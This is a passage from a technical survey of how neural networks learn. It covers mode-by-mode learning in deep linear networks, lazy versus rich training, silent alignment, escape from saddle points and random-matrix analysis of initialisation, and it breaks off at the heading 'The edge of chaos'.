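The modes still separate if the inputs are correlated rather than whitened, provided that the principal axes of the inputs coincide with the input directions of the modes. Saxe and colleagues found this to be approximately true of MNIST. They also used this condition to explain the benefit of pretraining, a common practice at the time, in which a network first learned to reproduce its inputs before learning the actual task. If the axes coincide, pretraining gives the network an aligned start with mode strengths near 1. A linear network with five layers of neurons learned the digits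 faster after pretraining than from small random weights, even counting the time spent on pretraining. Starting from random orthogonal weight matrices sped up learning just as much without pretraining.

The second test started from small random weights instead of aligned ones, and some runs used a nonlinear network. Saxe and colleagues generated 32 patterns, each with 1,000 output features, from a binary tree with five levels of branching. They flipped each feature with probability 0.1 from one level to the next, so patterns on nearby branches had similar features. They trained a linear network with 32 hidden units and a network of the same size with tanh activation functions, which are nearly linear for small inputs and level off for large ones. The calculated curves approximated both reasonably well. Over 100 random starts, they also measured how far the half-strength times departed from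 the formula, and they attributed the delays to competition between modes and to the levelling-off of tanh.

It is easy to read too much into the tanh network's agreement with the solution. A tanh unit with small weights operates in its nearly linear range, so early training is close to linear anyway. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the match may depend on the problem, and they expected the solution to become inaccurate once a network entered its nonlinear range. The linear network's agreement is more surprising, because small random weights are not aligned with the data.

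### Lazy and rich training

The assumption that a and b start out equal can go first. As in the two-weight example, c = a² − b² keeps its starting value, and (a² + b²)² = c² + 4u², so the equation for u′ becomes

u′ = √(c² + 4u²) (s − u).

If c is zero, this reduces to the sigmoid equation. If c is much larger than s, the square root hardly changes, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate. For example, with c = 10 and a tiny starting strength, the modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both reach half their target strength at almost the same time, about t = 0.07, with no plateau beforehand.

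In the weak mode, a then starts at 3.162 and ends at 3.178, while b goes from almost 0 to 0.31. Almost all the change is in b, and a acts as a fixed multiplier, much as in linear regression. This is lazy training, in which the network fits the data while its features change little. If c = 0, training is rich, and both weights grow from 0.03 to 1 as the mode strength rises from 0.001 to 1.

Researchers usually tell the two apart with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small gradient step on one example changes the network's output on another. A kernel that stays constant indicates lazy training. For a single mode, the kernel is proportional to √(c² + 4u²). In the weak mode, it rises from 10 to 10.2 if c = 10, and from 0.002 to 2 if c = 0.

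Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, dropped the requirement that the weights line up with the data. Following a method that Kenji Fukumizu published in 1998, they tracked W₁ᵀW₁, W₂W₂ᵀ and W₂W₁ instead of the weights. These matrices together obey a Riccati equation, a type of quadratic differential equation with a known solution. The method still requires whitened inputs and balanced initial weights, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. This balance condition is the matrix version of c = 0, and gradient flow preserves it. The hidden layer must also be wide enough for all the modes, and both the target and the initial product W₂W₁ must include every mode.

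Braun and colleagues proved that under these conditions the network reaches the global minimum and its hidden layer ends up with the structure of the task. In the example with s = 3 and s = 1, the weights into the hidden layer end with lengths √3 and 1 along the two modes, whatever the starting weights were. This holds even for large balanced starting weights, which produce fast exponential learning curves, so training can have a fast, smooth learning curve without being lazy.

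They illustrated this with a small task that links living things to their place in a family tree. A network with small random weights learned slowly and in steps, and its hidden layer came to represent two kinds of fish as more similar to each other than to birds or plants. With large random weights, learning followed a fast exponential curve and the hidden layer lacked that structure. With large balanced weights, learning was also fast and exponential, but the hidden layer had the structure. The trained networks all computed the same function. The two large starts led to different hidden layers because large random matrices are generally far from balanced, and the conserved quantity prevents training from correcting this. Small random matrices are always close to balanced, because both sides of the equation are close to zero.

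The solution also covers a network that has already been trained. If a balanced network has learned a mode with strength −s and the target changes to +s, then a = −b, and the weights are on the line that leads into the saddle point at the origin. In theory, the network never learns the new target. In simulations, rounding errors push the weights off the line after a long delay.

Braun and colleagues also tried to apply their predictions to nonlinear networks. When a linear network is trained on one task after another, their solution can be used before training begins to calculate exactly how much the network will forget. In networks with tanh or ReLU units, the weights quickly became unbalanced, forgetting was typically worse, and the predictions did not hold even approximately.

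### Between lazy and rich

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solution to initial weights that satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, where I is the identity matrix. Here λ corresponds to c, up to sign, and is the same for every direction in the hidden layer. The solution again requires whitened inputs, and the hidden layer must be exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. As λ approaches zero, the learning curves become sigmoids. As |λ| grows, the curves for all modes approach 1 − e^(−|λ|t).

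The layer with large weights keeps features unrelated to the task, while the layer with small weights learns the task's structure. Dominé and colleagues call this "semi-structured" lazy training, because the kernel stays constant even though one layer has learned it. When both layers start with large random weights, neither acquires the task's structure.

The imbalance also affects how well the trained network tolerates noise in its weights. Noise in the inputs affects all the networks equally, because they end with the same product W₂W₁. Noise in the weights raises the loss more when the weights are larger. For equal numbers of inputs and outputs, the sum of all squared weights at the end of training is Σ √(4s² + λ²), taken over the modes. For the target with s = 3 and s = 1, this sum is 8 if λ = 0 and about 21.9 if λ = 10, so weak noise in the weights raises the expected loss almost three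 times as much in the lazy network.

Equal layers aren't always best, though. Dominé and colleagues trained a network on one task, changed the balance between its layers and then trained it on another task. Larger positive values of λ gave faster learning and better results. They point out that LoRA, a popular method for adapting large language models, also trains a product of two matrices, but their evidence comes from networks with two linear layers.

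*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) showed that the sign of the imbalance matters more in nonlinear networks. The paper starts with a linear network that has one hidden unit, with a list of incoming weights w and one outgoing weight. If the outgoing weight is much larger (an upstream start), w turns quickly towards the target and training is lazy. If the incoming weights are much larger (a downstream start), the network first fits the data as well as it can without turning w, then turns w very slowly, so training is lazy for a long time and becomes rich late. In linear networks, fast rich learning happens only when the layers are balanced.

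With ReLU units, an upstream start can speed up rich learning. The direction of w determines which inputs turn a unit on, so turning w changes the network's features, and w turns at a speed proportional to the ratio of the outgoing weight to the length of w. For a unit whose outgoing weight and length of w have a product of 0.001, this ratio is about 1,000 if the squared outgoing weight exceeds the squared length of w by 1, 1 if the two are balanced, and about 0.001 if the imbalance is reversed. An upstream unit can therefore learn new features almost immediately, while its weights move very little in absolute terms.

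Kunin and colleagues tested this by training wide ReLU networks to imitate a narrow one with 100 inputs. Small upstream starts changed the features fastest and gave the lowest error on new data. They also report that upstream starts made the early layers of image networks easier to interpret and shortened the delay before networks trained on modular arithmetic could solve unseen problems. Linear theory correctly identifies the conserved quantity but not its effect in ReLU networks, where the same imbalance that makes a linear network lazy speeds up feature learning.

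### Silent alignment

The formula for aligned starts worked for a linear network with small random weights because of how training begins. While the weights are tiny, the product W₂W₁ is negligible next to M, and the equations reduce to W₁′ = W₂ᵀM and W₂′ = MW₁ᵀ. Both weights of a mode then grow like e^(st).

In the example with s = 3 and s = 1, the strength of the strong mode grows like e^(6t), while the crosstalk between the modes grows only like e^(4t). The strongest direction in the network's output therefore turns towards the strong mode, and its tilt away from that mode shrinks like e^(−2t). The network's other direction is perpendicular to the first, so it turns towards the weak mode. By t = 1.5 the tilt is a twentieth of its initial size. If the starting strength is 0.000001, the loss has fallen only from 5.00 to 4.98 by then. Alexander Atanasov and colleagues named this silent alignment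 in 2022, because the weights line up with the data before the loss changes much.

Braun and colleagues used their exact solution to track the crosstalk in a network with two inputs and two outputs. When training started from small weights, the crosstalk stayed near zero throughout. When it started from weights of intermediate size, the crosstalk grew, peaked when the modes were about half learned, and then disappeared. The aligned formula is therefore a good approximation for small initial weights but a poor one for intermediate weights, where learning and alignment overlap.

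Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, worked out how alignment separates from the fall in loss when training starts from random weights. They assume that the inputs are whitened, the outgoing weights start at zero, and the incoming weights start as a random matrix with perpendicular columns of squared length 2ρ. As ρ shrinks, the time needed for alignment stays the same, while the time needed for the loss to fall grows like ln(1/ρ). A mode with singular value s appears at about t = ln(1/ρ)/(2s). For ρ = 0.000001 this gives 2.3 for s = 3 and 6.9 for s = 1, close to the half-strength times from the aligned formula. Between these times the network moves from one saddle point to the next.

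They also note that the input correlation matrix Q drops out of the equations while the weights are tiny. So early alignment should also occur without whitening, although their proofs assume whitened inputs.

### Many modes at once

Learning in separate steps depends on gaps between the singular values. Martin and colleagues studied the case where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in proportion, so that the network must learn many modes with closely spaced singular values.

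At time t the network has learned the modes with singular values above ln(1/ρ)/2t and almost nothing of the others. This threshold falls as t grows. The loss falls in steps if the singular values are few and far apart, and smoothly if they form a continuous band, though the network still learns one mode after another. Simulations with 24 inputs showed the separate steps. In simulations with 500 inputs, the singular values of the trained network followed the predicted moving threshold, but these runs used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far smaller than any practical starting weights.

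Alignment can also become slower. In the small example, the tilt shrinks exponentially at a rate set by the difference between the two singular values. In a continuous band, neighbouring modes have almost the same singular value, so they take a long time to separate. If the hidden layer is too narrow for all the modes, only the strongest fit, and the alignment error falls only in proportion to 1/t because the weakest mode included is nearly as strong as the strongest one left out. If the hidden layer is more than wide enough, the error falls exponentially at a rate set by the weakest mode. The aligned formula is justified for small networks because they align before they learn, but these two stages are less clearly separated in large networks unless ρ is extremely small.

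Martin and colleagues still use special starting weights. In *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) instead draw every starting weight independently from a Gaussian, as in practice. They expand the expected loss as a power series in time, whose coefficients depend on the size of the target, the number of hidden units and the variance of the starting weights. The terms that dominate when these numbers are large determine whether training is lazy or rich. If the starting weights are very large, the target is negligible compared with the network's random initial output, and the network spends most of its training shrinking that output.

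Yarotsky and colleagues obtained the complete loss curve for a model whose incoming and outgoing weights are the same. Their solution covers any ratio of target size to number of hidden units, and it agreed well with their experiments. This model has no lazy limit. Because their target was the identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal, the solution can't show strong modes being learned before weak ones.

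## Random starting weights and the time spent near saddle points

Gradient descent from random weights could fail by converging to a saddle point, or by taking so long to escape one that training ends first. Theorems rule out such convergence when the saddle is strict. The escape time depends on how flat the saddle is, which in a deep network depends on how many layers start with small weights.

### Why descent does not end at a strict saddle

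In the two-weight example, training reaches the saddle at the origin only if it starts on the line w = −v, and random starting weights have probability zero of landing on that line.

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved the same for strict saddles in general. By the stable manifold theorem, a classical result about dynamical systems, the points near a strict saddle from which descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. A run that starts far away can also end at the saddle, but it has to step onto this surface at some point. The bad starts are therefore the points on the surface, the points that reach it in one step, the points that reach it in two, and so on. If the learning rate is small enough, each step is a smooth map that can be undone, and undoing it turns a set of zero volume into another,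 so each of these sets has zero volume. A countable number of such sets still has zero volume in total, so a random draw misses them all with probability one.

The learning rate η has to be below one over the largest curvature of the loss surface. Otherwise, a single step can move a whole region of starting points onto the bad set. For example, if the slope in some direction y equals y/η for every y between 1 and 2, every start in that range lands on y = 0 after one step. Such a slope requires a curvature of 1/η, which the condition excludes.

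The theorem also assumes that the curvature is bounded, that there are at most countably many saddles, and that the path converges to a point. Neural networks violate the first two assumptions. In the two-weight example, the curvature in v is w², which has no upper limit. The saddle points of deep linear networks form continuous families, so there are uncountably many. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) relaxed both assumptions, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extended the result to several related methods, including one that updates one block of weights at a time.

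Linear networks with one hidden layer have only strict saddles and no spurious minima, so gradient descent from random weights reaches a global minimum with probability one if it converges and the learning rate is small enough. This result does not bound how long training takes.

### How long a strict saddle can delay descent

Near the origin of the two-weight example, v + w grows like e^t. It takes about 4.6 units of time to reach 1 from 0.01, and about 13.8 from 0.000001. If v and w are random numbers between −1 and 1, only about one start in a million is that close to the line v + w = 0. A single strict saddle rarely delays training much unless its downward curvature is tiny.

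Descent is delayed for long only if it arrives extremely close to the bad set. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, first gave two simple functions on which this happens. In one, all the starts lie in an exponentially thin band around the bad line. In the other, descent begins far up a long slope, and the coordinate along which it must later escape halves at every step down. After 1,000 steps, that coordinate has shrunk by a factor of about 10³⁰¹. At the saddle it grows by half at every step, so it needs about 1,700 more steps to recover. Du and colleagues considered both examples unnatural because nobody would start training in such places.

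The main result of Du and colleagues uses an ordinary random start, either uniform over a cube or Gaussian. They constructed a function on which descent has to pass d saddle points in a row, where d is the number of weights, and proved that the number of steps grows exponentially with d, although the function is smooth and every saddle on the way is strict. While descent is near one saddle, the coordinates along which it will leave the later ones shrink. Suppose that each coordinate shrinks like e^(−2t) before its turn and grows like e^t when its turn comes. If the first saddle takes time T, the second coordinate has to make up a factor of e^(2T), which takes 2T. By then the third coordinate has shrunk for 3T and takes 6T to recover. The fourth takes 18T, and the tenth more than 13,000T. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, obtained an exponential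 delay with a function of only two variables.

In a deep linear network with aligned starting weights, the waits near saddle points overlap instead of multiplying, because the weak modes keep growing while the network learns the strong ones. Du and colleagues designed their function to be hard to optimize, and their proof gives no reason to think that the loss of a typical network has the same structure. But it does rule out any general theorem that guarantees a fast escape from a random start alone.

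### Random kicks

Some randomness during training is enough to avoid spending exponential time near saddle points. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analysed perturbed gradient descent. It runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient falls below a threshold, then moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around the current one. It waits a fixed number of steps before it can perturb the weights again. If a perturbation moves the escaping coordinate to about 0.001, growing to 1 takes about 6.9 units of time, however small the coordinate was before. On the function with d saddles, each escape then takes about equally long, so the total time no longer grows exponentially with d.

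The general bound on the number of steps is proportional to

(KB/ε²) · log⁴(dKB/(ε²δ)),

where K is the largest curvature, B bounds the size of the loss and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With this many steps the algorithm finds a point where the gradient is no longer than ε and no Hessian eigenvalue lies below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how quickly the Hessian can change from place to place. Ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² steps just to find a point with a small gradient, so avoiding strict saddles costs only the logarithmic factor. The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm. If the other constants stay the same, going from a million weights to a billion multiplies the bound by at most about five.

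Later work brought the setting closer to practice. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound of order 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, when each step uses a random sample of the examples instead of all of them. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) replaces the fixed limit on curvature with a weaker condition. As a result, the constants depend on the starting loss.

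### Degenerate saddles

These results all require a direction of negative curvature at the saddle, which the origin lacks in networks with three or more weight matrices. In a chain with one weight per layer, the loss is ½(s − a₁a₂⋯a_L)². Near the origin, the lowest-order term that depends on the weights is −s·a₁a₂⋯a_L, a product of L weights, so the first L − 1 derivatives are zero at the origin.

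Gradient flow from a random start can converge to a critical point that isn't a minimum if that point has no negative curvature. The function x³ has such a point at x = 0. Gradient flow from x = 1 follows x = 1/(1 + 3t), which approaches 0 but never passes it. The same happens from every positive start, so half of all starts get stuck. Perturbed gradient descent doesn't solve this, because its guarantee is met at any point with zero gradient and zero Hessian.

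A run with random starting weights is less likely to end at the origin for the chain of weights than for x³. Gradient flow preserves the differences between the squared weights, so a run can reach the origin only if all the weights start with the same absolute value, which has probability zero under a random draw. But this argument relies on a conservation law that is special to such networks, and it does not determine how long the escape takes.

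### The growth law

Suppose that r of the weights in the chain start at a small value a and that the others are of order one. Each small weight then grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other r − 1 small ones. Measuring time in suitable units gives

da/dt = a^(r−1),

which holds as long as the network's output is still far from its target. Dividing by a^(r−1) and integrating from the starting scale e up to 1 gives the escape time:

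- 1 − e for r = 1,
- ln(1/e) for r = 2,
- (1/e^(r−2) − 1)/(r − 2) for r ≥ 3.

| Small layers r | Time, e = 0.1 | Time, e = 0.01 | Time, e = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 50 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 333 | 333,333 | 333 million |

At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time is 100 steps, so four small layers (r = 4) with e = 0.01 need about 500,000 steps. Making the starting weights ten times smaller adds a constant 2.3 units of time if r = 2 but multiplies the time by a hundred if r = 4. A random kick also helps much less when r = 4 than at a strict saddle, because after a kick of size 0.01, gradient descent still takes as long to escape as it does when e = 0.01.

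Nearly all of this time passes without visible progress. For r = 4 and e = 0.01, the solution is a = 1/√(10,000 − 2t). After 3,750 units, a has only doubled, and after 4,950 units it is 0.1. If all the weights in the chain are small and the target is 1, the product is then 0.0001, and the loss has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4999. Almost all of the improvement comes in the remaining 50 units. A plot of the loss therefore shows a long plateau followed by a steep drop.

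The same exponent also applies to some nonlinear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes networks whose output is multiplied by c^L when all the weights are multiplied by c, a class that includes ReLU networks without biases. If the weights start at scale e, they stay near the origin for a time of order 1/e^(L−2). During this time their size hardly changes, but their direction settles.

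### Wide networks and the starting variance

Real layers have many units, so each weight can be tiny while the layer as a whole is not. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, studied linear networks with hidden layers of width w and independent Gaussian starting weights of variance w^(−g). They found that, as w grows, the location of the starting point changes sharply at g = 1. It is close to a global minimum and far from every saddle if g is below 1, and close to a saddle and far from every global minimum if g is above 1.

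The reason is how much a layer amplifies its input. A random matrix with this variance stretches vectors by a factor of order A = w^((1−g)/2), which is large for g < 1 and small for g > 1. A change to one weight matrix reaches the output through the other L − 1 matrices, which amplify it by up to A^(L−1). To correct an output error of order one, the weights need to move only about 1/A^(L−1), which is the distance to the nearest global minimum when g < 1. Setting the first and last matrices to zero makes every gradient vanish and gives the nearest saddle. Those two matrices have a size of order A, so the saddle is at a distance of order A.

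With four weight matrices and a width of 10,000, g = 0.75 gives A ≈ 3.2. A global minimum is then about 0.03 away, and the nearest saddle is about 3 away. With g = 2, A is 0.01, so the nearest saddle is about 0.01 away and the nearest global minimum is about 1 away. These figures leave out constant factors. Jacot and colleagues don't consider g below 1 − 1/L, because the network's starting output would then grow without limit as the layers widen.

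This nearest saddle is usually strict, because the matrices between the first and the last aren't zero. But its downward curvature is only of order A^(L−2), which is 0.0001 for g = 2 in the example. Escaping at that rate takes a time of order 10,000, similar to the 5,000 that the growth law gives for four small layers at scale 0.01. A saddle can therefore satisfy every condition of the strict-saddle theorems and still delay training about as long as a degenerate one.

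Jacot and colleagues tested the transition on networks with four weight matrices and widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. For g below 1, the plateaus disappeared as the width grew, and the loss fell exponentially, as it does in lazy training. At g = 1, the plateaus were about equally long at widths 100 and 1,000. For g above 1, they grew longer with width. They also trained networks to reconstruct a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. Networks with large starting weights fitted the given entries but predicted the others no better than a network that always outputs zero. Networks with small starting weights trained more slowly but reached a simpler solution, and their error on the missing entries approached zero.

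### From one saddle to the next

Jacot and colleagues proved that, if the width stays fixed and the starting weights shrink towards zero, gradient flow after such a start leaves the origin along the fastest route available. Along this route the wide network behaves like one with a single unit per layer, until it comes near a saddle where it has learned one mode. Escaping the origin takes a time proportional to ln(1/e) for two weight matrices and to 1/e^(L−2) for more, as in the growth law. Unlike the exact mode-by-mode solutions, the theorem allows any differentiable convex loss and needs neither whitened inputs nor aligned or balanced weights. It does require the strongest mode to be strictly stronger than the others.

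The theorem holds with probability one for up to three weight matrices. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues could prove only that it holds with probability at least one half, because they couldn't rule out descent getting stuck at the degenerate saddle at the origin or at other saddles connected to it. They expect the true probability to be one.

They conjecture that the same process then repeats. The network would move from the saddle with one mode to a saddle with two modes, behaving like a network of width two, and so on until it reached a global minimum. This would make gradient flow a greedy search for the solution with the fewest modes. In a simulation with four weight matrices, a width of 100 and a target of rank 3, the loss had three plateaus, and the network closely followed the predicted path.

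There are two obstacles to a proof. First, the starting direction at the origin is random, but gradient flow might approach the next saddle along an unfavorable direction. A small random perturbation near each saddle would fix that. Second, the Hessian at the later saddles has positive eigenvalues in the directions of the modes already learned, so descent can leave only through the remaining flat directions, which complicates the analysis. Kumar and Haupt made some progress on the later saddles by proving that gradient flow stays near a saddle with a group of inactive units for a long time, while the weights of these units stay small and settle into a direction. They describe the full sequence of saddles as an open problem for deeper networks.

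### Noise from random batches

The theorems in this section mostly concern gradient flow, which has no randomness after the start. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. This noise might seem to act like the kicks of perturbed gradient descent and shorten the plateaus.

In linear networks it doesn't, because the noise vanishes together with the gradient. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled training as a differential equation with random noise and calculated the noise for each mode. With a learning rate η and batches of b examples, the variance that it adds to a mode's strength u per unit of time is

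(η/b) · L² · 2(s − u)² · u^(4−4/L).

The noise from sampling the examples is zero at u = s, where every example already has the correct output, and also at the saddle, u = 0. Lee and colleagues had already pointed out that proofs of escape through noise need noise in every direction, and that sampling the examples often doesn't provide it.

According to the formula, the noise peaks while the network is learning the mode, when the mode reaches half its final strength with two weight matrices and 60% with four. Corlouer and colleagues suggest that the noise could therefore indicate when a network is about to finish learning a feature. The derivation assumes whitened Gaussian inputs, new examples at every step, and weights that stay aligned and balanced.

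In the experiments, these last two assumptions held only partly, but the noise still peaked before each mode reached its full strength. A network with six weight matrices learned its five modes in the same order with stochastic gradient descent as with gradient descent, but more slowly. The continuous model predicts the order correctly but not the speed. In one comparison, stochastic gradient descent needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the equation needed about 30.

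Noise in the targets has a different effect, because it persists after the network has fitted the data. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* that this noise can turn lazy training into rich training. In the two-weight example, finite steps slowly shrink the imbalance v² − w², but only until the error reaches zero. If random noise of ±1 on the target keeps the error near ±1, the imbalance continues to shrink, halving about every 7,000 steps at η = 0.01. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for wide networks with two weight matrices and one output. The first layer's weights shrink until training is no longer lazy, and then they turn towards the solution. This takes many steps because the speed depends on the square of the learning rate.

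### Only the small layers count

The growth law depends on the number of small layers r and not on the total depth L. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that this also holds for networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. If the first r layers start at scale e and the rest at scale one, the time to leave the first saddle is proportional to

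1/Γ for r = 1, ln(1/e)/Γ for r = 2, and 1/(Γe^(r−2)) for r ≥ 3.

Here Γ is the length of the vector obtained by averaging the target times the input. In a network with one output, Γ is the counterpart of the input-output correlation matrix. A 50-layer network in which two layers start with small weights escapes the saddle point in a time of order log(1/e), while a four-layer network in which all layers start with small weights needs a time of order 1/e².

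The proof uses the fact that a smooth activation function is almost linear for small inputs. In linear networks, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers. With an activation function σ, this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. For tanh this is about −⅔z³, which is −0.0007 at z = 0.1. The change stays negligible until the network has left the saddle, so the small layers grow together as in the linear chain.

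The assumptions are fairly restrictive. The network must have a single output and train by gradient flow on the squared error. The activation function must be smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero, which excludes ReLU. The inputs must have mean zero, and the layers that start at scale one must not block any direction of the signal. The network's starting output must also correlate positively with the target, which happens in only half of random draws because flipping the signs of the last layer's weights flips the sign of the correlation.

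Γ must also be nonzero, so the target needs some linear correlation with the inputs. If a target contains several nonlinear features, their contributions to Γ add up as vectors and can cancel. Rawal and DeWeese tested several ways of combining the features by predicting escape times in new conditions. Predictions using Γ were off by 0.8% on average, while predictions that added the features' strengths were off by 49%.

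They also trained networks on images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They used one measurement to fix the constant of proportionality, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times for other starting scales, other targets and the other data set. The predictions also held for gradient descent with finite steps and for random batches. The theory covers only the first escape, not the later stage when the activation functions leave their linear range and the network starts to learn the nonlinear part of its target.

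### The parity function

Some targets, such as the parity function, have no linear part. Parity is whether the number of ones among n bits is even or odd. If we write the bits and the answer as +1 and −1, parity is the product of the bits, and for n ≥ 2 its correlation with each single bit is zero. Γ is then zero, so the escape law does not apply.

Parity is also a standard example of a function that gradient descent can't learn efficiently when it has to find out which subset of the bits determines the answer. Any two parity functions agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the average gradient carries almost no information about which of the 2ⁿ subsets is correct. Michael Kearns proved that no algorithm that relies on such averages can learn all parities in a number of steps polynomial in n. Ordinary neural networks can represent parity, so gradient descent can't efficiently learn every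 function they can represent.

Deep linear networks can't represent parity, so Furman and colleagues studied this kind of difficulty in tree tensor networks instead. Each matrix in a deep linear network takes the output of one predecessor, whereas a node in a tree tensor network can take the outputs of several and multiply their entries together, with a trainable weight for each combination. If (1, 0) stands for the bit 0 and (0, 1) for the bit 1, a single node can compute AND, OR or exclusive-or. A tree of n − 1 exclusive-or nodes computes the parity of n bits.

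Their theorem covers any target that the tree can represent. If a local minimum of the loss has the smallest sum of squared weights among all settings that give the same output, it is a global minimum. Gradient flow that starts with this smallest-weight property keeps it throughout training. Furman and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. From any other setting that isn't optimal, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. Bad local minima therefore can't explain why parity is hard for these networks.

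They propose that very flat saddle points are responsible. In their example, every weight in the parity tree equals ½, so the network gives both answers the value ½ whatever the input. Any change that leaves one of the n/2 nodes at the bottom of the tree unchanged makes the output ignore two of the bits. Such an output has no correlation with parity, so it can't lower the loss. The node at the top has to change as well, or both answers keep getting equal values. The loss can therefore fall only through products of at least n/2 + 1 small changes, so within a distance x of the saddle it drops by at most a constant times x^(n/2+1).

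Furman and colleagues describe this as a saddle of order at least n/2. For 32 bits and a distance of 0.1, the drop is at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷, compared with about 0.01 at a strict saddle. If the weights followed the growth law with r = 17, leaving the saddle from a distance of 0.1 would take more than 10¹³ units of time. In a deep linear network, the flatness of the saddles depends mainly on depth, but here it grows with the number of bits in the problem.

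Furman and colleagues haven't proved that this saddle makes parity hard to learn. Their result describes the loss surface around one point and doesn't show that gradient descent passes near it. Kearns's theorem is about finding an unknown subset of the bits, while the saddle occurs when the target is the parity of all n bits, which is a single known function. Furman and colleagues conjecture that other hard targets produce similarly flat saddles.

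## Random matrices and the passage of signals through untrained networks

The estimates for wide networks in the last section used a single number for how much a random layer stretches vectors. But a random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound across the layers of a deep network. Random-matrix theory can predict the combined effect before any training.

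### Signals forward, errors backward

The gradient for a single weight is the activity of the unit it comes from multiplied by the error signal of the unit it leads to. The activity has passed through all the earlier layers. The error signal starts at the output and travels back through the transposed weight matrices of the later layers, and each unit on the way multiplies it by the slope of its activation function. If either signal shrinks by a constant factor per layer, the gradient becomes exponentially small as depth grows, and if either grows by a constant factor, the gradient can become exponentially large. These are the vanishing and exploding gradient problems.

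The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, describes both how signals travel forward through the network and how errors travel back. Its singular values are the factors by which the network stretches small changes to the input in different directions. Backpropagation multiplies errors by the transpose of the Jacobian, which has the same singular values, so it stretches errors by the same factors. In a deep linear network, the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices.

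### Products of Gaussian matrices

Suppose every layer has N units and every weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/N. On average, a layer's output then has the same squared length as its input. The ratio of the two varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of √(2/N), which is about 4.5% for N = 1,000. Over 100 layers the standard deviation grows to about 47%, so a typical vector still arrives with roughly its original length. This requires the variance of the weights to be close to 1/N. If it is 1.1/N, the squared length grows about 14,000-fold over 100 layers, and if it is 0.9/N, the squared length shrinks about 38,000-fold.

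The product of the weight matrices can stretch or shrink individual directions much more than a typical vector. Let λ denote the squared singular values of the product in the limit of very wide layers. Each added Gaussian layer leaves the average of λ at 1 and raises the average of λ² by the square of that average, which is also 1. With no layers, every λ is 1, so after L layers the average of λ² is L + 1 and the variance of λ is (L + 1) − 1² = L.

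Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, obtained the same variance from free probability, a theory of large random matrices. They also give the largest squared singular value as (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L, which is 4 for one layer, 28.5 for ten and 273 for a hundred. A 100-layer network therefore stretches a vector at most about 16-fold. The average of λ stays at 1, but most values are close to zero, and their formula for the full distribution implies that half of all directions shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁵ or more. An error vector sent back through such a network keeps a reasonable length on average, but nearly all of that length lies in a few percent of the directions.

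Saxe and colleagues had seen this pattern in 2013, before they had a formula for it. They multiplied random 1,000 × 1,000 Gaussian matrices and found that, as they multiplied more matrices together, most singular values of the product became close to zero while a long tail of very large ones remained.

### Orthogonal weights

An orthogonal matrix is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It preserves the length of every vector and the angle between any two. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so all its singular values equal 1 no matter how many matrices are multiplied. An easy way to make a random orthogonal matrix is to draw a Gaussian matrix and convert its columns into perpendicular vectors of length one.

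Saxe and colleagues introduced the term dynamical isometry for a looser version of this property, in which as many singular values of the Jacobian as possible lie in a narrow range around a single constant. Dynamical isometry requires preserving the length of a typical vector, but the Gaussian products show that this is not enough.

They tested the difference on the linear MNIST networks described earlier. Learning time grew with depth when the starting weights were independent random numbers, scaled to preserve the length of the errors passed back through the network, but stayed constant for orthogonal and pretrained weights. Choosing orthogonal weights, unlike aligned ones, doesn't require knowing the solution. Their advantage was modest at about six layers, the depth that large applications used at the time.

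The spread of singular values was a plausible explanation for this result, but not a proof that training would be faster. Wei Hu, Lechao Xiao and Jeffrey Pennington gave a proof for linear networks in 2020. To guarantee fast convergence to a global minimum, their proof needs a width that grows in proportion to depth if the weights are Gaussian, but one that doesn't depend on depth if they are orthogonal. The Gaussian requirement fits the calculation above, in which the squared length of a vector varies by about √(2L/N) after L layers, so N has to grow with L to keep the variation small.

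### The edge of chaos

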